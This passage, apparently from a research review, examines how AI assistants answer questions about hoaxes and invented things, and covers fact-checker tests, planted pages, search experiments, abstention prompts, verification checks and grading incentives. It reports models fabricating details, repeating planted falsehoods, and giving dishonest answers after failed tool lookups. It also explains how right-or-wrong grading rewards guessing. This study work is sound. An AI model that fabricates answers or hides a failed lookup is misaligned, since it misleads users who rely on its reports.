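Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested whether published corrections help. Over five months, it asked several AI models about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it had written about them. It recorded 39 major errors, and multiple models gave false information at both stages.

One of the claims was that Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. No such ban existed. The claim came from videos styled as news reports. Their audio imitated a Sky News editor, and Full Fact judged it almost certainly AI-generated. A user who had seen the videos could easily ask why Starmer banned Mamdani, which presupposes that he did.

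Full Fact chose claims that it was already checking, so they are not a random sample of what people ask. The 39 errors show that the failure occurs with real hoaxes, but not how often it occurs with ordinary questions. Errors from before the debunk was published are easier to excuse, because the models may have had no correction to find. A model that still gave the false account after publication had either not retrieved the correction or not used it.

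Comparing single answers from before and after a debunk is also unreliable, because the same model can answer differently from one day to the next. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025 on some days and wrongly answered 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. To show that a debunk changed an answer, a study would need to repeat the question on several days before and after the debunk was published.

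NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots corrected the narrative about three-quarters of the time on average. AI summaries in search engines did worse, but still corrected it in a majority of cases. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

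That question was about a major attack with plenty of independent reporting. A small festival that doesn't exist has none, so a search may find only a planted page about it. NPR's result therefore supports trusting assistants somewhat more on prominent news, but provides little evidence about obscure invented names.

### Faithful to the source and still false

An answer that repeats a planted page isn't fabrication, because the retrieved text supports it. The table compares three answers about festivals.

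| Answer | Does the retrieved text support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Melbourne Short Film Festival dates from 2018", from a page about that festival | Yes | Yes |
| "Melbourne Screams started in 2009", from a planted page | Yes | No |
| "Melbourne Screams started in 2009", with no source | No | No |

A grounding test can catch the third answer but not the second. An answer copied from the planted page would score 100% on FActScore if it were checked against that page. Telling a model to rely only on retrieved text would also make this worse, because it makes the model less likely to use knowledge that might cast doubt on the page.

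The bixonimania answers may have matched the preprints' description of the condition, but they left out the statement that the whole paper was made up. If a search system splits papers into short passages, as many RAG systems do, the model may receive the symptoms without the disclaimer. The same could happen with Melbourne Screams if a search tool returned the name from Jung and Gonen's paper but not their explanation that they had invented it.

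An answer can also repeat a false claim from a source and add a fabricated detail. Perplexity gave the condition's prevalence as one in 90,000, a figure NDTV does not trace to the preprints. If the preprints did not contain it, Perplexity took the condition from a source and invented the prevalence.

### Counting, judging and confirming sources

The earlier calculation of what an empty search proves assumed that a search never finds a page about something that doesn't exist. To drop that assumption, let f be the probability that a search for a nonexistent thing finds a page describing it as real. As before, n is the prior probability of nonexistence and c is the probability that the search finds a real thing. Then:

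P(exists | page found) = (1 − n)c / ((1 − n)c + nf)

For most names, f is tiny, so a matching page is excellent evidence that the thing exists. If n is 0.1, c is 0.95 and f is 0.01, the probability that it exists is above 0.99. A hoax raises n, because most people who ask about the thing have probably met its name through the hoax, and it raises f, because it comes with its own pages. If both are 0.9, the probability falls to about 0.10.

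An assistant might try to guard against this by counting sources. Suppose that, before the search, the festival is equally likely to be real or not, and that each of three pages has a 0.8 chance of appearing if it is real and a 0.2 chance if it isn't. If the pages are independent, finding all three raises the probability that the festival exists to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.98. If two of them copy the first, they add no evidence and the probability is 0.8.

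Copying is easy, and AI-generated text makes it easier. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the Pravda network, a group of sites linked to Russian disinformation, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims, an average of about 17,000 articles per claim. Requiring several sources would also exclude many small real festivals, which may have only one page.

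Judging source quality works better against a personal website like Germain's than against a hoax that imitates the signs of quality. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university and a researcher because she expected models to give them weight. Another hoax imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and attributed an insult about Moldovans to Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament. TechBriefly (2025) reports that six assistants, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the attribution as fact.

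Restricting a model to vetted material avoids many such imitations. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which this approach looked promising, though only on claims from one fact-checking organisation. But a curated collection is unlikely to cover a small film festival, real or invented.

Independent confirmation is the strongest of these tests because it requires a second source with its own evidence. The *Cureus* article fails this test despite its peer review, since its information about bixonimania came from the preprints. An assistant has to follow the citation to notice this, because checking that the article appears in a different publication isn't enough.

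Full Fact applied this kind of test to a supposed photograph of Earth from NASA's Artemis II mission. *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* reports that Full Fact's researchers searched NASA's official channels, the mission's galleries, legitimate news coverage and the astronauts' social media pages, and did not find the image. The check is convincing because NASA had every reason to publish a genuine photograph.

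A small festival may have no equivalent of NASA's galleries, so a lack of confirmation proves much less. If a model found only the planted page about Melbourne Screams, it could justifiably answer, "One website gives 2009 as the starting year, but I found no venue, film-maker or news report that independently confirms the festival exists."

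## The same questions with and without search

A search for an invented festival may find nothing, a real festival with a similar name, or a page that describes the invented one as real. Researchers can test whether search helps overall by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off. The results of such tests seem to conflict. In one large comparison, search made models less likely to decline questions that have no answer, while in another it halved one model's rate of unsupported claims. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the questions were about.

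### Nine models, with and without Wikipedia

Xie and colleagues, whose test includes the question about how many eggs tigers lay, collected 594 unanswerable questions and matched them with 594 answerable ones of similar subject and length. Nine models answered all 1,188 questions from memory, then again with up to ten Wikipedia searches allowed per question. Abstention has much the same broad meaning as in PhantomBench.

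Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered average abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The paper's figures for them, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative changes. The drop in abstention is also slightly too high, because the nine models' individual rates without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%, which makes the drop 5.9 points.

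One small open model, Hermes3-3B, has a large effect on the averages. The table gives abstention rates in per cent with and without that model. The last two columns are recalculated from the individual models' results.

| Why the question has no answer | Nine models, no search | Nine models, search | Without Hermes, no search | Without Hermes, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows (146 questions) | 65.0 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
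| False premise (192) | 69.6 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| Missing context (256) | 27.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 23.2 |

False-premise questions are the closest to a question about an invented festival. With search, Hermes's abstention rate on these questions fell from 83.4% to 33.7%, which accounts for 62% of the average fall across models. Without search, it answered only 24.0% of the matching answerable questions correctly, so its high abstention rate probably came from declining to answer most questions. The rate for Llama 3.2-3B, the other very small model, fell from 77.7% to 64.2%. The other seven models' rates fell by 2.4 points on average, or about five questions each, though two of them improved.

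A fall that small could come partly from the marking. The marks given by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched a human's on 84 of 100 replies. Its instructions also include a rule, only for search, that a reply doesn't count as an abstention if the model expresses doubt but keeps searching or trying to answer, so replies written with search may have been marked more strictly.

Few of the questions, if any, contain invented names. Most of the false premises attach a wrong property to something real, as the tiger question does. One source of the missing-context questions, ALCUNA, uses artificial entities, so a few invented names may have come from there. A model can reject the tiger question using what it learned in training, so search can only distract it from a correct reply. It has no such knowledge about the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, so search is less likely to make its reply worse.

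### What the searches brought back

Some of the failures resemble conflation. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, it answered from memory that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon, which are real lizards, and explained that they eat rodents. The search had found a near match for "dragon", and the model had reversed which animal eats which to fit it.

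Kimi-K2 made a different mistake when asked for the coordinates of Atlantis. From memory, it replied that nobody had confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising site. People have published many theories about where Atlantis was, so a search for its location finds plenty of apparent answers.

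Xie and colleagues then gave six of the models, excluding the two very small ones, other sources to search. The first row of the table averages the same six models' results from the main comparison.

| Source searched | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Abstention on unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 52.5 |
| Wikipedia, 2025 copy | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 71.1 | 47.9 |
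| Collection of web pages without Wikipedia | 70.1 | 50.1 |
| Live web | 72.3 | 46.5 |

The models were most accurate with the live web, but their abstention was also worst. All six abstained less than they did without search, by 4.2 to 7.9 points. This is better evidence that search can do harm than the nine-model average, because the result doesn't depend on any one model. But the published figures combine all three kinds of unanswerable question, so they don't show how much of the fall came from false premises.

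The researchers suggest that unanswerable questions are harder for models to recognise because the web contains so much material, some of which looks like an answer. To examine this, they had a model label each retrieved passage by whether it indicated a problem with the question, for example by describing the matter as unknown. They then grouped the unanswerable questions by the passages the search had returned.

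| Passages that signal a problem | Abstention, average of six models (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 16.2 and 19.6 |
| Some, up to half | 50.3 | 36.0 and 57.1 |
| More than half, but not all | 76.2 | 72.4 and 83.9 |
| All | 92.4 | 89.4 and 98.6 |

The pattern is strong and holds for every model, but the passages may not have caused all of it. For a question such as where Atlantis lies, the uncertainty is well documented, and a model may already know about it from training. Also, the labelling model could only answer yes or no, so the top row probably combines passages that support a false answer with irrelevant ones.

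Such signals appeared in only 13.0% to 21.8% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions, depending on the model. They should be rarer still for invented names, because few people write that something does not exist. A search for Melbourne Screams would therefore usually return passages of the kind in the top row.

### More searches and longer conversations

Allowing more searches did not help models abstain. When the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar fall in abstention in their Minecraft test when models could request more passages.

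Extra searches also cost money. Xie and colleagues measured the cost per correct response, where a correct response is either a right answer or a proper abstention:

TPC = Σ cost(q) / Σ correct(q)

The weighted token count for a question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the number it reads, plus 500 for each search. The average rose from 381.9 without search to 765.0 with it. For most models, the count was highest when they answered a question that had no answer, because they kept searching for something they could not find.

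GPT-4o-mini also abstained less often on an unanswerable question when earlier questions in the conversation were answerable, but its abstention rate stayed about the same when the earlier questions were unanswerable too. If someone planning festival submissions asks about three real festivals before asking about Melbourne Screams, the assistant may be more likely to give a date for it.

### Search and cited claims

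Search looks much more useful in a test of questions that mostly have answers. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model added two follow-up questions to each conversation, and the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims.

A judging system then looked up the sources and, where necessary, read the full text. It marked a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist as cited or did not support the claim:

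H = hallucinated claims / verifiable claims

For programming, the researchers counted whole responses instead. A response failed if it contained, for example, a software package or function that does not exist. The table gives the rates in per cent for the two models tested with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
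|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus's average fabrication rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The improvement varied by subject, and each model got slightly worse on one. Both models are older than the current Claude and GPT models, so these rates are out of date.

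For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself failed, either because the cited work did not exist or because the model got its details wrong. Search cut these failures from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. This is encouraging because an invented paper is a nonexistent thing, though one made up by the model rather than the user. Search gives the model real papers to cite, so it has less need to make one up.

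Subtracting these failures from the totals leaves the claims that cited a sound reference that did not support them. That share fell from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus but barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 47.2% to 46.2%. One likely reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers whose full text they had not read. The figures are approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

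The large improvement is possible only when the right page exists. If a user asks about a real medical guideline, a good search returns it, and the model can replace a guess with the correct recommendation. There is no right page for Melbourne Screams, so the model can improve only by not guessing.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

Search often returns pages that are about the right subject but don't answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Sufficient Context*, using three sets of questions. They call the retrieved text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, a page about the Melbourne Short Film Festival is insufficient for a question about when Melbourne Screams was founded, but a planted page that gives the year as 2009 is sufficient.

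Retrieved text made all three leading models in the test less likely to abstain from answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Gemini probably declined every question without retrieval because of how the researchers posed them, so its fall is weak evidence about the effect of retrieval. GPT-4o's change is small, so Claude is the clearest example.

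The models gave correct answers to some of the questions they had stopped declining. Even with insufficient text, the leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, mostly because they already knew the answer. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing every time the text is insufficient. They trained a simple formula to decide when to withhold an answer, based on whether the text was sufficient and how confident the model was. It improved accuracy by up to 10% on the questions the models answered. For questions about invented names, refusing whenever the text is insufficient would lose no correct answers, because there are none.

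An older test shows that models can give mostly wrong answers when they remember few of the right ones. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, gave models five Wikipedia passages and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the passages did not contain the answer. On one set of questions whose passages lacked the answer, GPT-4o-mini replied "unanswerable" 44.1% of the time, answered correctly 2.0% of the time and was wrong the other 53.9%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was wrong 95.8% of the time.

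Neither study used invented names, and Joren and colleagues even removed the false-premise questions from one of their sources. But both give reason for caution about search, because related text may make a model more likely to answer.

### Search and invented names

Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which search the web before answering, often abstain when asked about the names in PhantomBench. They did not measure how often this happens, so the observation can't be compared with the percentages above. They attribute the abstentions to searches that return no matches, but web searches seldom return an empty page. The assistants may instead have received results that never mentioned the name and noticed that it was missing.

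They add that search is less likely to help with rare real terms, because it may find only a few pages and the model may then fill the gaps in them with invented details. In health care and national security, an assistant may not be allowed to search at all.

Fan and colleagues tested invented and obscure things separately in a smaller set of 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for invented and obscure items. One question asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, an artwork that does not exist. Another asks for the dimensions of a real but little-known work by Abir Karmakar. Models abstained more often on the invented items and made more mistakes about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure artwork because it leaves a few traces in the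 training data, while an invented one leaves none.

This does not necessarily contradict Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat invented names much like rare real ones. Their evidence was a correlation, and the two rates can rise and fall together from model to model even if one is always higher. The kind of name may also matter, since much more of "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" than of "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" would have appeared in a model's training data.

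The smaller test measures how models behave on invented items, but its published discussion does not compare results with and without search. Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test comes closer. Its items are real but missing from the searchable wiki, and one search more than tripled correct abstention. This supports the view that search helps when a model knows nothing about the subject.

### Adding up the kinds of result

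A simple sum shows how search can reduce fabrication about some names and increase it about others. Let p(k) be the share of questions that lead to a result of kind k, and let f(k) be the share of those on which the assistant fabricates. The overall rate is then:

F = Σ p(k) f(k)

Suppose 1,000 users each ask about a different invented name, and the assistant fabricates 400 answers without a search tool. The table shows what might happen with search. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies.

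| What happens | Questions | Share fabricated | Fabricated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not search | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Empty result | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Unrelated pages | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Near match | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Page describing the thing as real | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 25.5% | 255 |

Silent conflation counts as fabrication here because no page gives 2018 as the starting year of Melbourne Screams. Repeating a planted page's claims is not counted as fabrication, so of the 50 cases with a planted page, only the five in which the assistant adds its own details count. If the assistant repeats the planted page's claims in 40 of the 50 cases, including those five, then 290 of the 1,000 users receive a false answer.

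In this example search cuts fabrication from 40% to 25.5%. Near matches follow only a quarter of the questions but produce almost half of the fabricated answers. If some of the unrelated pages become near matches, the overall rate changes by:

ΔF = Δp × (f(near match) − f(unrelated pages))

Suppose the names resemble real ones more closely, so that 550 questions lead to a near match and only 100 to unrelated pages. The share of near matches rises by 30 percentage points, and the fabrication rate is 40 points higher for near matches than for unrelated pages (50% versus 10%). The overall rate therefore rises by 12 points to 37.5%, nearly the 40% rate without search. Once near matches exceed about 61% of results, fabrication is more common with search than without it. This can happen only because the example assumes that a near match is more misleading than having no evidence.

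The published studies differ in both parts of the sum. Xie and colleagues mostly asked about familiar subjects, for which a search finds many related pages, and the models could often have rejected the false-premise questions from memory. The programming and research questions in *HALLUHARD* usually had a correct page to find, and the table does not include that kind of result. The assistants that Jung and Gonen tested may have found few pages with names similar to the invented ones.

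A single score for an assistant with search therefore depends heavily on which names the testers choose. Searches for invented drug names such as "Clutterine" might return a near match on only 100 of 1,000 questions and unrelated pages on 550. With the other numbers unchanged, the assistant would fabricate 19.5% of the time on those names and 37.5% of the time on festival names with 550 near matches, even though it handles each kind of result the same way.

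## Instructions and checks that produce a report of absence

Developers can make an assistant more likely to report absence without retraining its model, by changing the model's instructions or adding a check between the search and the answer. But either change can make the assistant withhold answers about real things, so each needs testing on answerable questions too.

### A line stating whether the lookup worked

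Sethi and colleagues tested models on lookups that always fail and got their largest improvement from a short addition to the prompt. Before answering, the model must write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction says to choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value, and lists examples such as errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. With this addition, the dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87% (six of 688 responses), and only one response got worse.

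Two other instructions helped less. Replacing the original instruction to rely on the tool's value with one to verify the result lowered the rate to 4.51%, while adding the verification instruction to the original lowered it to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the status instruction also lists most of the failures in the benchmark, which may explain part of its advantage.

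The researchers split the 16 kinds of internal system into two halves to avoid choosing an instruction that only suited their test questions. They compared five candidate instructions on one half, then ran the winner once on the other. The 0.87% covers both halves. The only result they report for the held-out half alone uses CrewAI's standard prompt, with which the status line cut the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09%. Across both halves, it cut the rate from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. The instruction also works with prompts written by other people, though less completely.

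The team also read the standard prompts of nine agent toolkits. None included instructions for handling errors or unusable results, so developers who rely on those prompts need to add their own.

Software can also read the status line, so an application could hold back any answer that lacks it. At least 99.69% of the responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while 45.8% to 49.1% of the responses without the line contained fabrications. The line doesn't guarantee that the rest of a response is accurate, because some responses correctly began with FAILED and then gave a false reason.

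Every lookup in this benchmark failed, so the results don't show how often a model would write FAILED after a successful lookup. Web search also raises two problems the benchmark did not cover. First, FAILED can mean that the search timed out or that it ran and found no match, and only the second justifies telling a user "I found no festival of that name". A third status, such as NO MATCH, would distinguish these cases, though Sethi and colleagues did not test one. Second, the model might write OK after finding the Melbourne Short Film Festival's page, because 2018 looks like a usable answer to a question about Melbourne Screams.

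### Permission to abstain

In their comparison of answers with and without search, Xie and colleagues also tested four remedies on six models:

- Permission: the prompt warns that the question may be unanswerable, in which case the model should briefly explain why and answer "I don't know".
- Permission with examples: the prompt adds five sample questions, three of them unanswerable, such as one about the capital of the moon.
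- Self-assessment: the model first classifies the question as one to answer or one to abstain from.
- Added documents: for each question, the researchers put ten short, machine-written texts into the searchable collection, explaining why the information is unavailable.

The last column gives the same cost measure as before, in weighted tokens per correct response.

| Remedy | Abstention on unanswerable questions (%) | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Cost per correct response |
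|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 71.4 | 732.6 |
| Permission | 60.2 | 69.9 | 554.8 |
| Permission with examples | 63.4 | 69.6 | 583.6 |
| Self-assessment | 61.5 | 69.9 | 663.9 |
| Added documents | 53.8 | 70.9 | 736.4 |

The three prompt changes raised abstention by 11.5 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. They also reduced the cost per correct response.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If that share is u, the change in the share of correct responses, in percentage points, is:

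Δ = 11.5u − 1.6(1 − u)

This is positive when u is above about 0.12. Half of Xie and colleagues' questions were unanswerable, but the share may be much smaller for a real assistant. If 50 of 1,000 questions have no answer, the average prompt change would produce about six more correct abstentions and 15 fewer correct answers. A developer might still accept the lost answers, because an invented answer can do much more harm than a missing one.

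The effects also differed widely between models. Permission alone raised abstention by 17.2 points for Llama 3.3-70B but reduced its accuracy by 5.5 points. With self-assessment, the same model's abstention rose by 15.4 points with no loss of accuracy. For o4-mini, permission raised abstention by only 3.3 points, while permission with examples raised it by 10.6. Developers therefore need to test the wording on the model they use.

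Self-assessment is particularly weak on invented names because the model sees only the question, before any search, and the prompt tells it to treat a question as answerable if a search could settle it. "When did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival start?" looks like such a question. Repeating the assessment after the search would let the model use the results, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

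"I don't know" is also less informative than a report of absence. A better instruction for an assistant with search would be to give the name it searched for and say that none of the results were about it.

Adding documents raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that the search may have ranked these documents too low, or that other passages outnumbered them. On the open web, nobody could write such documents in advance for every name a user might invent.

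### Missing evidence and wrong evidence

Telling a model it may abstain works much better when evidence is missing than when it is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from two standard sets. Each model received the same questions with different groups of five passages. In one group, every passage contained the evidence for the correct answer. In another, the passages covered related subjects but none contained the answer.

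For the misleading group, a program took a correct passage and replaced the answer with a false one of the same type. For example, in a passage that named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, it changed the name to Anne Archer. The other four passages did not contain the answer. The program could make a suitable replacement for 532 of the questions, and the model should abstain on all of them.

Setiawan compared five ways of deciding whether to answer. Three are prompts: one that doesn't mention abstention, one that tells the model to abstain if the passages lack enough information, and one that also makes it reason about this first. The other two have the model give a second answer, from memory. In one, the model abstains if its two answers conflict. In the other, the system abstains if a separate model finds a passage that contradicts the answer from memory. Both ignore the memory answer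 if the model has low confidence in it.

The table shows how often the models answered. The first column averages the published rates for each model and question set.

| Method | Answer missing (%) | One false passage (%) | Correct passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 6.2 | 58.2 | 91.7 |
| Permission to abstain | 0.3 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| Permission with reasoning | 0.0 | 37.8 | 78.5 |
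| Comparison with memory | 0.1 | 13.3 | 33.4 |
| Passages checked against memory | 0.2 | 14.0 | 54.7 |

When the models were allowed to abstain, they almost never answered if the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the time if one passage was false. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name or value. The instruction depends on whether the passages contain enough information to answer. A false passage does, so a model can follow the instruction and still give the wrong answer.

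When the passages were correct, permission to abstain also turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers had been right. Checking against memory lost far more correct answers. The direct comparison made the models abstain on 49.8% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, and the passage check did so on 31.0%.

A memory check would also do little against a planted page about Melbourne Screams. Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, declined to answer from memory on 95% of one question set, so comparing its answers with memory only reduced its acceptance of false passages in that set from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model that has no memory of an invented festival likewise has nothing to check against a page that gives 2009 as the festival's first year.

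The kind of question also mattered. When allowed to abstain, the models accepted false passages on 62.9% of questions that mostly need one fact, but on only 20.3% of those that combine several. Setiawan suggests that a false name is more likely to disrupt a longer chain of facts, which makes the mistake visible. A question about a festival's founding year needs only one fact, so models are more likely to accept a false passage about it.

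These results may not hold for larger models. Of 200 edited passages checked, 26 contained an obvious mismatch, such as a brewery in place of the Dutch Empire. Excluding those passages slightly increased the average rate of false answers, so they do not explain the failure. The experiment applies most directly to planted pages, because each edited passage states something false about the right subject. Setiawan did not test cases like the page about the Melbourne Short Film Festival, which is true but describes the wrong festival.

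### Checking whether the passages suffice

A developer can move the decision to abstain into a separate step instead of leaving it to the model that writes the answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on 93.0% of 115 difficult cases when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87.0% without the example.

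Their definition handles ambiguous names well. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Such a check might have prevented a mistake that Leung and colleagues found in their RAG system when they asked which stock exchange listed a company called Retail Emporium. The documents did not contain the answer, but the system answered the New York Stock Exchange because irrelevant passages mentioned New York.

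Other checks examine a draft answer. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) compares each claim in the draft with each retrieved passage, then combines the results to label the answer as supported, refuted or lacking sufficient evidence. Only a supported answer reaches the user. On a test built from multi-step questions, the system had a macro-F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages how well a system identifies each of the three labels.

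But Qiu and colleagues had trained their system on other examples from the same test set. On a different set, labeled only safe or unsafe, their system scored 0.33 for finding unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.74. A developer therefore can't assume that a checker with a high score on constructed examples will catch fabrication elsewhere.

Checking a draft also takes time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that use agents, describes a version that searches again for evidence on each claim and estimates that this roughly doubles the time to answer. Such a system can't correct a claim if the collection it searches doesn't contain the correct information, and it may cite irrelevant evidence because the format requires a citation. If a draft gives a founding year for an invented festival, the system must therefore be able to delete the year when it finds no support, instead of searching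 until it has something to cite.

### Checking whether the passages are about the right thing

A sufficiency check can still mistakenly accept the right kind of answer about the wrong person or thing. An identity check compares the thing on the page with the thing in the question. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a related idea to RAG answers.

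Comparing names alone is an unreliable way to tell whether two records describe the same thing. *HELEA* (2026) studies how to match records in different databases, where "Romeo and Juliet" may be a play, a film or a ballet. A rule that compared names ranked the correct record first 82.5% of the time on one standard test. On a related set designed to include different things with the same name, it judged only 41.1% of pairs correctly. These are different measures, so the gap between them is only approximate.

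More details help models tell people apart. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical people from the Mongol world. Given only names, all five models failed on all five pairs of different people with identical names. With source evidence, which could include dates, relatives and political setting, the models scored 87.76% to 100% on a broader set of 98 comparisons across languages.

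For an assistant with search, an identity check could work as follows:

1. Record the name, type, place and date that the question gives for the thing.
2. Record the same details for the thing each page describes, copying its name exactly.
3. Compare the names. Ignore capitals and small spelling differences, but treat a missing distinctive word as a mismatch unless the page shows that both names refer to the same thing.
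4. Compare the type, place and date. A clear conflict rules out the page even if the names match.
5. If no page passes, report absence and mention any near match only as something different. If a page passes, look for independent confirmation before stating that the thing exists.

The table applies this procedure to "When did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival start?"

| Search result | What the check finds | Answer |
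|---|---|---|
| Empty result | There is no page to compare, and the search ran without an error. | I found no festival of that name. |
| Near match: the Melbourne Short Film Festival | The type and place match, but "Screams" is missing and nothing connects the two names. | I found no festival called Melbourne Screams. There is a Melbourne Short Film Festival, which dates from 2018. Did you mean that one? |
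| Planted page giving 2009 | The name, type and place match, but no independent source confirms them. | One website gives 2009, but I found no independent evidence that the festival exists. |

The near match and the festival in the question are both short film festivals in Melbourne, so only their names distinguish them. The two Adams Townships in Ohio have the same name but are in different counties. The planted page passes every comparison because its author can choose details that fit.

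The result of the comparison should also determine which facts the model receives. In the earlier test with the Adams Townships, Gemma 3 12B sometimes identified a passage as outside the question's scope but still used the answer in it. *MDER-DR* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a model compare two entities and return only "SAME" or "DIFFERENT", which software can read. If the result is "DIFFERENT", the software could remove the page's facts before the model writes its answer, but keep the name for a flagged alternative.

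Sethi and colleagues' results support checking whether the lookup worked, and the results on historical names support comparing details beyond the name. Removing mismatched facts and looking for independent confirmation are reasonable steps, but none of these experiments tested them on invented names. None measured the effect of the whole procedure either.

The main risk is rejecting a real thing because the user and the page call it by different names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", which refer to the same team. A strict name check could reject the team's own page, and the assistant might then tell the user that it found no such team. A fair test of the procedure would include small real festivals under slightly wrong or alternative names and count how often the assistant fails to recognise them.

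## Training models to say that nothing was found

Training, unlike instructions and checks, changes the model itself, and it can make the model either more or less likely to say that it found nothing after a failed search. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. The result therefore depends on how the grader scores answers that say nothing was found.

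### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, a guess has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty L | A guess pays when p is above | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
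| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | −3 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, even if it is certain to be wrong. A made-up founding year for the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival cannot be right, but it would not lower the model's score. Any penalty makes that guess a bad choice, provided the model can tell that the guess is unlikely to be right.

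Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading answers as simply right or wrong rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. They find this fault in mainstream benchmarks and propose that a test's instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. Under the rule above, a confidence target of 75% corresponds to L = 3.

### Search agents rewarded only for right answers

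A search agent is a model that can search several times before it answers. Developers usually train these agents on questions that all have answers in Wikipedia, and reward them only when their answers match the correct ones. This training doesn't penalize wrong answers, and it includes no questions for which the correct response is "nothing found". Search-R1 was trained this way, and it never abstained after an empty list of search results in Chandradevan and colleagues' tests.

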